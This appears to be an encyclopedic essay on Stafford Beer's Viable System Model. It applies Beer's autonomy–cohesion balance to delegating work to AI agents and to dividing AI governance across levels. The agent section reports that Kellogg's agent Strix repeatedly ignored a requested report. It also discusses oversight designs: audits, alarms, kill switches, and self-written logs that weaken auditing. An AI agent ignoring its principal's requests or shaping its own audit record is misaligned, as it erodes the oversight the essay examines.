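# Stafford Beer's autonomy–cohesion dilemma applied to AI agents and federated AI governance

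## What Beer said about autonomy and cohesion

The Viable System Model describes the functions that any organisation or organism needs to survive in a changing environment. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British operational researcher, developed it over about thirty years. He had run production control in a steelworks before becoming a consultant, and he was a founder of management cybernetics, the study of communication and control in organisations. His largest application of the model was Project Cybersyn, in Chile under President Allende. Much of the model deals with balancing autonomy and cohesion. The parts of an organisation need freedom to cope with their own surroundings, but the whole can act as one system only if that freedom has limits. Since 2025, cyberneticians, management scholars and software builders have used Beer's treatment of this problem to decide how much to delegate to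 AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions) and how to divide AI governance between levels of authority.

### The five systems

In a company with ten bakeries, each serving its own part of a city, the bakeries are System One, the operations. They do the work the company exists to do, and each has its own ovens, staff, customers and manager.

Ten bakeries that draw on one flour depot can easily disrupt one another's supply. If one manager hears that flour is short and orders double, and the others do the same, the depot runs dry. A week later every bakery has too much flour and stops ordering. System Two, coordination, damps such swings, for instance through a delivery timetable. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer confined it to "the regulation of oscillatory behaviour" and warned that users of the model were most likely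 to make mistakes with System Two and the audit function. Coordination does not need an office or a title. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer described foremen who kept each other informed over tea or by telephone, and a department whose productivity responded within one eight-hour shift to the stock piling up in another department twenty miles away. A team of scientists needed at least three days to obtain the same measurements. He had also seen managers forbid such contacts because they bypassed central authority.

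System Three controls present operations. In the bakery company, an operations director does this by dividing money, staff and equipment among the ten bakeries and looking for gains that no single bakery could make alone. Because the director mostly sees reports, the company also needs an audit function, System Three Star, in which an inspector visits unannounced, counts the flour and tastes the bread. These visits are rare, but they pick up details that the weekly figures leave out. System Four studies the environment and the future, such as wheat prices or a supermarket about to open nearby. System Five decides identity and policy, including whether the company is a craft baker or a cheap supplier, so it has to balance the needs of current operations against what System Four expects. Systems Two to Five form the metasystem, the functions that hold the operating units together.

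One kind of message skips most of this routine reporting. A baker who finds glass in the flour, for example, should report it immediately rather than wait for the weekly report. Beer called such alarms algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they can also announce unusual success. He took the idea from the brain, which filters out most sensory information before it reaches the cortex, so an animal needs a separate route for danger signals to survive.

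These systems are functions, and Beer insisted that his boxes "are not boxes on an organizational chart". An owner with one shop may perform all five. Each bakery in the chain also needs all five: it has people at the ovens, a shift rota, a manager who divides up the day's work, someone who notices what the neighbourhood is starting to buy, and some idea of what sort of shop it is. Beer called this nesting recursion and stated it as a theorem: "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". The company is in turn one unit of the city's food trade. So the question of how much freedom to allow a part arises in the same form at every level. Beer found that managers rarely accept this and tend to regard the levels above and below them as different in kind from their own.

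### Variety, and why head office runs out of it

Beer measured a system's complexity by its variety, the number of distinguishable states it can be in. He took the term from the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Suppose that on one morning each bakery is in one of four states: selling as planned, running out of bread, overstocked, or closed by a broken oven. Ten bakeries then have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states, and an eleventh would bring the number to 4,194,304.

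Ashby's law of requisite variety links this count to control. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, went through the reasoning. A regulator that makes the same response to every disturbance leaves the outcomes as varied as the disturbances were. A regulator with two responses can at best halve the variety of the outcomes, one with three can cut it to a third, and so on. If V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

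V(E) ≥ V(D) / V(R).

The ten bakeries, each with four possible local states, have 1,048,576 joint states between them. If each joint state needs its own instruction, a head office that wants bread on every shelf has to write that many instructions, which no head office can do. Ten managers, each with one response to each local state, need only 40 responses in total, and those 40 combine to cover every joint state. This favours autonomy, but only to the extent that the bakeries' problems are separate. If one manager deals with a shortage by taking flour that another was counting on, the solution creates a disturbance at the other bakery.

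Head office can also cut down what it has to look at, which Beer called attenuation. A daily count of bakeries in trouble has only eleven possible values, from none to ten. But a director who learns that three bakeries are in trouble doesn't know which three, or whether to send flour or an engineer. Beer said that a visitor from Mars who studied company organisation charts would conclude that the managing director's brain weighed half a ton. He worked out a similar loss caused by managers' limited time. Explaining an hour's work in full takes another hour, so seeing ten colleagues, two at a time, would take five hours. If the manager can spare only ten minutes, each pair gets two minutes, and Beer put the reduction in variety at 30 to 1.

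### How much constraint

Since the centre cannot absorb the variety of the units, the units must absorb most of it themselves. This is what Beer meant by autonomy in *Brain of the Firm*, where an autonomous branch is "responsible for its own regulation" and a firm would soon stop functioning if its senior managers had to think about every small decision.

But a bakery that chose its own name, suppliers and prices and kept all its takings would be a separate business. Beer therefore wrote that a division "does what it likes", provided only that it continues to belong to the organism. In practice, this meant that the division must work within the intentions of the whole, accept the coordination of System Two, and submit to System Three, which may sacrifice one division's needs to those of the others. Beer accepted that System Three could even ask a division to go into liquidation, and he thought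 this possibility made many divisional managers aggressive towards colleagues they should have cooperated with.

Beer's last step is to specify how much the metasystem should intervene. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes page 158 of Beer's *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), where Beer says that the metasystem must intervene to some degree, but "should make only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness".

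*Stafford Beer* (Corfield, 2023), a page on the online wiki nLab, gives a catchier version of the rule called the "Law of Inter-recursive Cohesion", which says that a viable system should develop maximum autonomy in its parts, where maximum means "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Corfield cites no book for this wording, and it is not among the rules from *The Heart of Enterprise* that Beer reprinted in 1989. That list does contain a Law of Cohesion, but it is an equation about variety and does not mention maximum autonomy. The sentence on page 158 is safer to cite because it is the nearest equivalent that can be located in Beer's work.

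Beer's equations are harder going. In his diagrams each unit lies on a horizontal line that joins its environment, its operation and its local management, while the connections among units, and between units and metasystem, run vertically. The First Axiom of Management (page 217) equates the "sum of horizontal variety disposed by n operational elements" with the variety disposed on "the six vertical components of corporate cohesion". In plain words, whatever scope the ten bakeries have to go their own ways, the ties that keep them one company must match it. The VSM Test's *Viable System Model*, a reference page for users of the model, lists the six vertical channels. In the bakery company they would look like this:

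- Intervention and regulation: direct orders and company rules, such as a ban on selling yesterday's bread as fresh.
- Allocation of resources: the place of the resource bargain, an agreement that gives a unit resources and freedom in return for agreed results and an account of them. A bakery manager might get a budget, two apprentices and a free hand with the menu, and owe a sales target and a monthly report.
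- Coordination through System Two, such as the flour timetable.
- Monitoring through System Three Star, such as the unannounced inspection.
- Links between operations: one bakery makes the dough for three others, which cannot then change their recipes at will.
- Links through the environment: two bakeries share a street, and a price cut in one empties the other.

The metasystem limits a bakery directly through orders, the resource bargain, coordination and audit. Shared dough and shared customers restrict the bakeries even when head office does nothing, though Beer thought that these links also needed deliberate design. Since the axiom fixes only the sum, one kind of constraint can replace another. A company with a good timetable and a well-made resource bargain can manage with fewer orders.

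Managers cannot opt out of this balance. Beer's first principle of organisation was that the varieties of management, operations and environment "tend to equate" whether or not anyone plans it, and that designers should make this happen with the least damage to people and the least cost. If the bakeries cannot cope with what their customers want, customers will leave until the bakeries can cope with those who remain.

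The Law of Cohesion (page 355) applies the same accounting to every pair of neighbouring levels. The variety of the units that is accessible to System Three at the higher level equals the total variety disposed by the units' own metasystems. Suppose each bakery manager handles shortages and surpluses without help and reports only whether the oven works. The operations director then faces two states for each of the ten bakeries, or 2^10 = 1,024 combinations instead of a million. If the director insists on approving every flour order, the director needs the capacity to deal with all million combinations again.

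Beer's example was the corporate takeover, in which buyers always promise that the new subsidiary will keep its autonomy. He called this "poppycock", because the connections between the buyer and the subsidiary inevitably take up some of the subsidiary's variety. Autonomy in the model "does not mean zero interference". He thought the opposite mistake, leaving the subsidiary's variety wholly intact, was just as dangerous because the buyer is then likely to become the target of a reverse takeover.

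Counting states is easy for ten imaginary bakeries but very hard for a real firm, so the equations are more useful for finding a missing or overloaded channel than for calculating how free a unit should be. Beer hoped that freedom could be calculated. In a passage that Thomas quotes, he called it "in principle a computable function of systemic purpose as perceived", and admitted that this sounded heartless. The systems scholar Peter Checkland, reviewing *The Heart of Enterprise* in 1980, objected that units Beer "would dearly like to call autonomous" get only as much freedom as suits the cohesion of a system whose definition is taken for granted. The objection has force, because the least constraint that keeps a bakery chain together depends on the chain's purpose, and people inside it may disagree about whether that is to sell cheap bread or to keep ten neighbourhoods supplied. Beer knew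 this difficulty well, and wrote that the worst confusion of his career concerned the purpose of a health system, on which there were as many answers as there were interests. Managers can follow his rule of constraining no more than the purpose needs only after somebody has settled what the purpose is.

### From the nervous system to first principles

*Brain of the Firm* appeared in 1972, and Beer added to it for the second edition of 1981 without changing the original argument. He compares the firm to the human body. Divisions correspond to limbs and organs, local managements to nerve centres along the spine, and the board to the cortex. Autonomy here is close to what physiologists call autonomic control, as when two opposed sets of nerves speed up and slow down the heart without conscious thought.

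Beer himself pointed out a weakness in comparing an organisation's units to bodily organs. The units are "themselves self‐conscious", whereas organs do not deliberate. He wrote that if the heart had a little mind of its own, it would soon suspect the liver and the kidneys of perfidy. Divisional managers who also sit on the main board are in much the same position. They help to frame a policy as board members, then find it incomprehensible when they receive it as an instruction to their divisions.

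Some readers took the whole model for an analogy. Beer denied this, and in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he rebuilt it without the physiology, starting from what is necessary and sufficient for any system to be capable of independent existence. Thomas describes the result as a long treatise of logical argument, illustrated with dialogues between imaginary managers. Beer's practical advice on autonomy hardly changed, but his justification for it did. In 1972 he had argued that a division must accept limits because it was part of an organism. He now derived those limits from the balance of variety across six channels and between every pair of levels. Recursion, which the earlier drawings had only indicated, became an explicit theorem. This also makes self-conscious units less of a problem for the model, since we should expect a unit that is itself a viable system to have its own idea of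 its purpose.

The second derivation is more general than the first, but it is still an argument, not an experiment. Beer held that nobody can prove a model, only fail to falsify it. His confidence rested on decades of paid consulting and on other people's applications of his work, which he said no one had systematically archived.

### Centralisation, decentralisation and the word "dilemma"

Beer opened the twelfth chapter of *Brain of the Firm* by dismissing centralisation versus decentralisation as a "bogus dichotomy". The body controls breathing in both ways. Breathing continues without conscious direction, but a person can decide at any moment to take a deep breath, and the automatic system then copes with the consequences. A bakery company can likewise leave baking times to the shops, fix hygiene rules at head office, and settle flour deliveries by a timetable that belongs to neither.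 Whether such a company is centralised therefore depends on the kind of decision. The answer can also differ between levels of recursion, because a bakery with great freedom from head office may have a manager who allows the staff none.

Beer worried about a metasystem that stops doing its own work. He observed that board members have usually risen through operations, and that when something goes wrong there, they "dive down into the problem that they understand so well" and never come up again. The company then has a great deal of control and no foresight. Decentralising the whole firm slightly would not fix this, because the fault lies in particular functions.

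Beer does not use the word "dilemma" in the three constraints on a division, the rule on page 158, the First Axiom or the Law of Cohesion. Looking back in 2001, in a passage that Thomas quotes, he spoke of "the difficulty of understanding the role of autonomy". The word "dilemmas" is Thomas's, and it refers to a somewhat different worry, that people might use a science of control to deny human freedom. "Autonomy–cohesion dilemma" is best read as a later label for a difficulty that Beer believed an organisation could resolve by design.

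## Deciding how much to delegate to AI agents

An AI agent that has to ask a person before every step saves that person little work, but one that never has to ask may do things that nobody can answer for. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026), management scholars at the University of Salford, treat this as a case of Beer's autonomy–cohesion dilemma. They argue that a useful AI system cannot depend on human direction at every step, but that treating it as fully autonomous causes problems of accountability, institutional trust and alignment (keeping the system's behaviour in line with what people intend).

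Fletcher and Khan also interpret the faults of language models as weak or missing functions. They attribute sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to a weak System Five, because the model lacks an identity steady enough to resist pleasing the user. They link prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden by an outsider in a web page or email, to weak Systems Two and Three, and hallucination, the confident invention of facts, to a poor connection between Systems Three and Four. These are interpretations, and other readings fit about as well. An agent that obeys hidden instructions might equally lack a settled purpose, which would be a System Five fault. Fletcher and Khan did not test whether strengthening an agent's System Five makes it less sycophantic. Their reading is more useful as a list of questions for builders, such as where coordination between agents happens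 and which alarms can interrupt routine work.

An agent's authority is also separate from its capability. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) defines levels of autonomy by the authority a designer gives a system. A copilot and an autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action first. An organisation can therefore give an agent more or less freedom without changing its model.

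### A procedure for delegating

A procedure for delegating to AI agents follows from Beer's rule that the metasystem should intervene only as far as cohesion requires, although Beer didn't leave one himself. Much of it is already in a guide for co-operatives by Walker (2022), who helped set up a wholefood co-operative in 1980. Suppose each of the bakery company's ten bakeries now has an AI agent that orders flour, prices the bread left at closing time and answers customers' messages.

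The company starts by stating the agents' purpose and the boundary of their job. A purpose such as "bread on the shelves until closing, with little left over" supports more freedom for the agents, because it still applies on mornings that nobody foresaw, which a list of instructions wouldn't cover. But it doesn't settle how much waste is acceptable when a bakery can avoid empty shelves only by baking too much. That is a System Five decision, and the agent will make it by default if the owner hasn't. When setting the boundary, the company should state which decisions stay with people, such as hiring.

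The company then sorts the agents' decisions by whether it can undo them and whether they affect other agents. A person approves irreversible decisions beforehand, such as signing a year's contract with a mill. Rules govern decisions that touch shared resources, such as the flour depot. Each agent makes the remaining decisions alone. If an agent marks down the rye loaves too early, the company loses a little money and the agent can do better the next day, so waiting for approval would usually cost more than the mistake. But small mistakes add up, which is an argument for giving agents less freedom. An agent can issue hundreds of unnecessary refunds before anyone looks.

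Beer's own concern is how a unit's actions affect other units. Reversibility matters more in regulated businesses. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) starts from the case of a computer systems architect at a retail bank, whose regulator wants to know who authorises each act by an agent, how the bank proves this afterwards and how it undoes the act. Its design separates proposing an act from deciding on it, issuing it and verifying it. A probabilistic layer proposes the act, and a policy engine decides on it by applying fixed rules, so auditors can replicate the decision. By Ashby's law, though, fixed rules can handle only as many kinds of case as their writers provided for, so a person still has to decide the unusual ones.

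*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) instead divides work between AI and people by function. Universities have to judge the quality of hundreds of research outputs, which is System Three work. The paper proposes giving the repeatable part of this work to generative AI while people keep the judgement in coordination and policy. This is quicker than sorting individual decisions but cruder, because a repeatable judgement can still do lasting harm to a researcher whose work is marked down.

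The next step is the resource bargain. Walker's version includes rules, agreed in advance with the worst case in mind, about when a unit loses its autonomy. A bakery agent might get £400 a day for flour and access to its own shop's sales data. In return, it would report daily figures for waste and empty shelves, and it would lose the right to order if it overspent twice in a week. *The Ultimate Framework Makes a Comeback*, Appelo's simplified version of Beer's model for consultants, also counts budgets, rate limits and guardrails among the controls that stop agents from serving themselves at the organisation's expense. Appelo also argues for generous terms, because a customer service agent who needs written permission to compensate a customer is "an agent in name only". But a budget limits only what costs money, so it does little to prevent false or insulting messages to customers, which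 cost almost nothing to send.

The agents also need coordination rules. Ten agents that read the same rumour of a flour shortage could repeat the managers' double ordering within minutes. A delivery timetable prevents this, and so does a lock that lets only one agent at a time change the depot's order book. Appelo's example is a shared protocol that keeps agents from duplicating work or colliding. Good coordination rules replace approvals, which is a reason to allow agents more freedom elsewhere. But if an agent has to consult nine others before it can change the price of a bun, coordination has become a restriction. Companies are more likely to have too little coordination than too much, and Beer reprinted a journal's warning that managers often fail to see why they need System Two.

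In the audit, a reviewer picks decisions at random and checks the actual order or message rather than the agent's summary. This gives the company another way to find out how routine decisions went, so it can stop approving them in advance. If the reviewer finds faults that the summaries left out, the company has good reason to give the agent less freedom. The audit has to stay occasional, because inspecting every decision would amount to approving each one again.

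Random inspection is slow, so the company adds an alarm channel. Fletcher and Khan count incident reports, security thresholds and emergency kill switches as attempts at Beer's algedonic signals, and warn that organisations often fail because they filter out danger signals or treat them as a nuisance. Walker advises sending people information only when something has changed. A bakery alarm might go off when an agent orders five times the usual amount of flour, or when a customer writes about glass in a loaf. With dependable alarms, people can leave the agents alone for long stretches. But the triggers shouldn't rest on the agent's judgement alone, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation may see nothing to report. Where damage would spread faster than anyone could respond, the alarm has to stop the agent automatically, or the decision should require approval.

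Finally, the company widens or narrows the agents' freedom according to the results, preferably for one kind of decision at a time. Walker would strengthen the metasystem only after trying better scheduling, better information and a different division of resources. Belshaw, a practitioner, argues for widening in *Introducing RACK* because a caseworker whose AI tool can draft, summarise and cross-reference can handle more unusual cases without passing them upwards. Speed is another reason for widening. *Delegated Autonomy in Multi-Agency Viable Systems*, a peer-reviewed study of crisis response, holds that autonomy matters particularly in volatile conditions that call for rapid decisions, but it does not cover how reliable software would be with the same freedom. A company should narrow an agent's freedom when the agent meets the forfeit conditions in the bargain, and for a while after changing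 the underlying model, because the old audit results describe a different system.

### Kellogg's Strix

A small group can do much of this informally. Walker's five-person co-operative, which blended and packed wholefoods from 1980 to 1985, had no formal structure and met weekly for about ten minutes, because everyone was in the same room and knew how the work was going. By contrast, an AI agent may have no information about what it did even an hour ago unless it has a record to read.

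Tim Kellogg, a software builder, had to deal with this in Strix, a personal assistant that manages reminders, does research and sends messages unprompted. In *Strix the Stateful Agent*, Kellogg (2025) describes building it over a couple of weekends, before learning of Beer's model. Strix's instructions include the warning "If you didn't write it down, you won't remember it next message." In January 2026, Kellogg's *Viable Systems* examined Strix and a coding agent called Lumen function by function.

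System One is Strix's use of tools to search the web, edit files and send messages. For System Two, Kellogg relies on Git, a program that records changes to files and helps merge conflicting versions. A lock also ensures that incoming messages are handled one at a time, so two processes can't alter the same memory at once. Lumen can queue its own future tasks, which keeps projects from interfering with each other.

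The scarce resource for System Three was money. Kellogg moved Strix from pay-as-you-go credits to a subscription with usage limits. This capped the cost, but Strix went offline at odd times during one day when the allowance ran out. Strix had already gone down once because its small rented machine ran out of memory. System Three also covers priorities, and both agents keep a list of the day's top three.

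For System Four, Strix wakes every two hours, checks sources such as the social network Bluesky, and then works on something or stays silent. System Five consists of stored descriptions of the agent's character and values, and Kellogg thinks it is the most important function. Lumen was already busy without explicit values, but Kellogg found that it became useful and autonomous only after he added them. Strix Research, the agent's own website, lists values, boundaries and relationships as the minimum specification for such an agent. A second model checks each message Strix sends for unwanted habits, such as idle questions that prolong a conversation, and prompts Strix to reconsider when it finds one.

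Kellogg admits having had difficulty with algedonic signals. Strix records its successes in a "wins" file, and the last seven days of entries go straight into its memory as encouragement. tkellogg's *VSM*, a set of notes in Strix's voice from January 2026, also lists some warnings, including failed tool calls and changes not saved to Git. The notes usefully distinguish alarms, which must be fast enough to correct what is happening now, from audit, which analyzes causes later. By that standard Strix has few proper alarms, and the wins file mostly carries good news. Its audit is also weaker than the logs suggest, because Strix writes its own event log, and System Three Star exists to check that kind of report. The Git history is better evidence because it preserves the changes themselves.

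Strix's permissions roughly follow the sorting by reversibility. It may edit its notes and working files freely, but has to save each change to Git, where Kellogg can see it and restore an earlier version. It may change its own program only by submitting a proposal, which Kellogg installs by hand. Kellogg set this rule mainly because restarting the program takes administrator rights that Strix lacks. The two also made a small resource bargain. Strix had repeatedly ignored a request for a report on "AI psychosis", so Kellogg made the report a condition of access to a code repository for its favourite research topic. Strix delivered it five times faster than agreed.

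Kellogg reports that agents built this way can work for days on hard problems. But the report covers only one builder's two agents, with no comparison version, so nobody can tell how much of this ability came from the values rather than the model, the memory or the two-hourly schedule. Kellogg concludes that such agents cannot be controlled like ordinary software, only "meta-controlled" through their values. Yet the spending cap, the lock and the lack of administrator rights all limit Strix whatever its values file contains, and a builder who copied only the values would leave out the limits that are easiest to verify.

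### Efficiency against flexibility in Factorio

*Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) applies Beer's model to a different trade-off. Factorio is a computer game where players build automated factories. Miners, furnaces and assembling machines are System One, and the conveyor belts that keep them supplied are System Two. System Three balances production, System Four chooses new technology and plans expansion, and System Five sets the mission, such as launching a rocket by a certain time.

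Kant is concerned that gains in efficiency tend to reduce flexibility, and vice versa. An assembly line makes one product faster than a worker can, but the worker can switch to another product. Kant identifies this trade-off with the tension between Systems Three and Four. It also arises when a company reviews how much freedom its agents have. If the bakery company judges its agents only by today's waste, it will gradually remove every option that doesn't reduce waste, including some that the agents would need when a supermarket opens next door.

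Kant wants to train and test agents in the game, with an evaluator that cuts off supplies or power partway through to test whether the agent adapts. The game's community already measures output in science per minute. Novices' factories score up to about 30, and advanced ones score 200 to 1,000 or more. This is a position paper, and Kant ran no experiment. But the proposal would provide a score that others could compare under the same disturbances, which Kellogg's account lacks.

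### Ten agents and one reviewer

The bakery agents can show how the procedure divides up a reviewer's time. All the numbers here are invented. The ten agents make 2,000 decisions a day between them, and one reviewer can check 360, which in an eight-hour day allows 80 seconds for each. If every decision needed approval, 1,640 would still be waiting at the end of the first day. The company divides them up like this:

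| Decisions | Number a day | Control | Checks by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 50 | Approval beforehand | 50 |
| Touching shared resources | 250 | Coordination rules; the reviewer confirms that agents followed them | 250 |
| Local | 1,700 | Random audit | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 360 |

Suppose that each local decision has the same chance p of being faulty, independently of the others, and that the reviewer recognises a fault on sight. The chance that a sample of n decisions contains at least one fault is then

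1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of local decisions are faulty, the probability that a day's sample of 60 contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 0.5% are faulty, the probability falls to 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%, although the agents are still making eight or nine faulty decisions a day. At that rate, it takes ten days of sampling, or 600 checks, to reach 95%. One day's sample without a fault is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 5% but very little evidence that it is below 0.5%, so the company shouldn't give the agents more freedom on that basis alone.

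Ten days may be soon enough to discover that an agent discounts rye bread too early, but it is far too long if an agent has told a customer with an allergy that a loaf contains no nuts. Sampling gives a good estimate of how often faults occur, but it usually misses any particular fault because each local decision has only a 60 in 1,700 (about 3.5%) chance of being inspected. Rare and serious faults therefore need alarms that check all 1,700 decisions for a few danger signs, such as any message that mentions allergies.

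Alarms take up the reviewer's time too. If the company sets aside 20 of the 60 audit checks to deal with them, the chance of finding a fault at the 5% rate drops from 95% to about 87%, which seems acceptable. It would gain more by having software enforce the coordination rules. That could free the reviewer from the 250 checks on shared resources, leaving time to sample 310 local decisions a day. A sample of that size would contain a fault about 79% of the time even at the 0.5% rate. The calculation is less reliable if faults cluster. For example, if one agent misreads a price list and gets everything wrong for an afternoon, a random sample can miss all of that afternoon's decisions.

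### Signs of too little and too much autonomy

The clearest sign that agents have too little autonomy is a queue of decisions awaiting approval. Agents sit idle, and bread goes stale before anyone approves the discount. It is a worse sign if the queue disappears when nobody has added reviewers or changed the rules, because the reviewer has probably started approving decisions unread. Approving all 2,000 in eight hours would leave about 14 seconds for each. The company can check its records for approvals made within a few seconds and almost no refusals. It can also add an obviously wrong order to the queue and see whether the reviewer approves it.

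Too much autonomy shows up more between agents than within any one of them. Two agents may book the same delivery van, or the agents of two bakeries a couple of streets apart may cut prices to win each other's customers. Duplicated work, as when two agents answer a customer who wrote to two shops, is easier to overlook because each copy may be good. A coordination rule, such as a booking system for the van, is usually the remedy for both conflicts and duplicated work. If a manager instead requires approval for everything, the agents will still lack information about one another's plans, and their work will also have to wait for approval.

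## Dividing AI governance between levels

No single body can write the rules for all AI the way a bakery company can for its own agents, because cities, states, national governments and international bodies each hold part of the authority. Beer's principle of recursion suggests dividing the work so that each level performs all five functions and has enough freedom to do so.

### Pérez Ríos's four stages

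José Pérez Ríos, a cybernetician at the University of Valladolid, had turned this principle into a design method by 2008, and he applied it to AI in *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* (2025). US regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) can illustrate the method's four stages, although he does not discuss that case in detail.

The designers first define the system's identity, purpose and boundaries. American regulators would have to decide whether their purpose is to prevent catastrophes or to protect people from every harm AI can do, since each purpose requires a different kind of regulator. Like Beer, Pérez Ríos accepts that observers may disagree about the purpose.

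Next, the designers split the environment into smaller environments and give each to an organisation that can cope with its variety. They record the result in a table with a row for each level and columns that include its purpose, its stakeholders and the laws that bind it. The same system can be split in several ways, such as by region or by sector, and a hospital's diagnostic software belongs both to a region and to the health sector.

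In the third stage, the designers check whether each level has all five functions, whether those functions have what they need, and whether they work. A state that demands safety reports but employs nobody who can understand them would fail this check. Finally, the designers check that the levels fit together, particularly their System Fives. A state that wants to protect its residents and a national government that wants to speed up the industry might each have all five functions and still fail this last check.

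For AI, Pérez Ríos distinguishes seven levels: the individual, the local community, the region, the country, Europe, the world and the planet. Individuals may lose skills by relying on AI. Regional authorities may control its use too tightly and neglect what local communities need. He finds no proper organisation with clear rules at the world level, so each player can seek its own benefit. He takes most of these harms from existing literature, and the model is useful mainly for sorting them by the level at which someone might act.

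He does not apply the third and fourth stages to any real institution. For example, he quotes the provision of the EU's AI Act that prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act authorises it. This provision clearly puts cohesion ahead of national autonomy, but he doesn't examine whether Europe needed it.

### Faults of too much and too little control

Pérez Ríos's taxonomy lists 26 recurrent faults, which he calls pathologies. Four concern the structure of levels, 17 the five functions, and five the information channels. Several involve a poor balance between autonomy and cohesion.

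When a middle level is missing, its work passes to the level above or below, or nobody does it. Pérez Ríos imagines a country with national and local AI bodies but none that deals with regional effects, which makes policies inconsistent and leaves some places with fewer resources than others.

System Three can intervene too much or too little. A government that micromanages local agencies' AI tools stops them from responding to local needs. If its guidelines never reach those agencies, it leaves gaps between places. Pérez Ríos also describes an agency that centralises control over every AI project without building coordination or audit. Loosening that control would not be enough, because the agency would have no other way to hold the projects together.

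Weak auditing lets bad practices continue unnoticed. One example in AI is a lack of independent assessments of how AI affects vulnerable groups. Units that pursue only their own ends are called "autopoietic beasts"; "autopoietic" describes systems that produce themselves. Pérez Ríos imagines an AI ethics board that is more interested in expanding than in getting ethical policies adopted.

He gives AI examples for 21 of the 26 faults and leaves the other five general. Two of those five directly concern autonomy. In one, System Two starts giving orders instead of providing a service. In the other, System One is too powerful for the metasystem to restrain. An AI example of the first would be a standards body whose voluntary format becomes a condition of doing business. An example of the second would be a few developers with far more money and expertise than their regulators.

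All 21 examples are hypothetical, and Pérez Ríos leaves a detailed review of remedies outside the paper's scope. The taxonomy also has no threshold for how much intervention is too much. A federal official might describe a state with its own AI law as an autopoietic beast, and state officials might describe the federal official's response as excessive intervention by System Three. Both sides would be using the terms correctly, so they would need another way to settle the disagreement.

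### Agents that belong to different organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides governance by how much authority the organisations behind a group of agents have in common. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which published it in August 2026. They use the vocabulary of risk management rather than Beer's five systems, so the report treats much the same problem separately.

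Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them, as the bakery company can with its ten. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree on themselves or a mediating party sets. The bakeries' agents would come under federated governance if they bought flour on an exchange alongside the agents of mills and rival bakers. In *open environments*, there is no central authority, so an organisation has to distrust unknown agents by default and verify each interaction. Voluntary standards can provide some shared rules.

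An organisation may change tier without noticing. For example, a service designed for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer uses an AI agent to deal with it.

The failures of the singular tier also occur in the federated one. Agents misread one another's messages, pass errors along a chain, reveal one party's information to another, or agree without checking. They may also act on requests that nobody authorised, or work faster than people can review. Federation adds conflicting incentives among participants and uncertainty about how other organisations' agents will behave, and no participant can correct the whole system alone.

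Control is therefore divided. Each organisation still governs its own agents, while a participation agreement binds all participants and shared infrastructure supports the other controls. This infrastructure can include identity registries and common logs, which help people trace faults across organisations. Controls from the singular tier remain useful, especially structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of passing on free text.

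Reid and colleagues illustrate structured handoffs with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in one sentence, and a booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket for a flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form instead, the empty box for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. One company can impose such a form on its own agents. If the booking agent belonged to a travel firm, the two companies would have to agree on the form, and somebody would have to maintain it.

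Some evidence suggests that this kind of coordination matters. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. But when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were connecting agents by design, so much of the advice about federation concerns systems that are only beginning to appear.

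For each risk, the report identifies who can act and describes the gap where no existing body can. This is a practical way to find the missing levels described in Pérez Ríos's taxonomy, because an organisation chart may show a body at every level even though none has the power to apply the necessary control.

### Common rules that create options

*Cohesion Spectrum* (Velitchkov and Grant, 2026), an essay, separates two kinds of autonomy, which shows how accepting common rules can add to a participant's autonomy as well as reduce it. Participatory autonomy is the discretion that people actually have after complying with the rules. Consequential autonomy is the range of decisions that becomes available to them because the arrangement exists.

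Their example is HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses. A website has almost no participatory autonomy over its request format, because browsers would fail to connect if it invented its own. In return, its owner can reach anyone on the web and link to any other site, neither of which was possible before the protocol. A draft on ivo's blog makes a similar point about employment, which takes away choices about working hours and dress but gives employees clients to pursue and problems to solve that outsiders never get.

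A common form for AI incident reports could work in the same way. If five developers had to report to 50 states and each state designed its own form, the developers would have to maintain 250 reporting procedures in total. With a shared form, they would maintain five. Each state would give up designing its own form, but it could combine its reports with those of other states and look for patterns that no state could see alone. It could still set its own deadline and penalties and decide how to respond to each report.

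Velitchkov and Grant point out that people benefit only from options that they care about and have the skills and resources to use. A state with no technical staff, for example, would gain little from a national database of incidents. They also contrast HTTP with Amazon, where a seller gets access to a global market but cannot negotiate the commission, the search ranking or the returns policy. As participants come to depend on such an arrangement, whoever controls it can demand more from them, in money or in compliance. The fact that an arrangement offers a new option therefore doesn't show that all its rules are necessary. The essay is a conceptual argument and does not measure either kind of autonomy, but it explains how a common rule can leave a participant with more freedom overall.

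### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster called the audit requirement a first for a state ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026).

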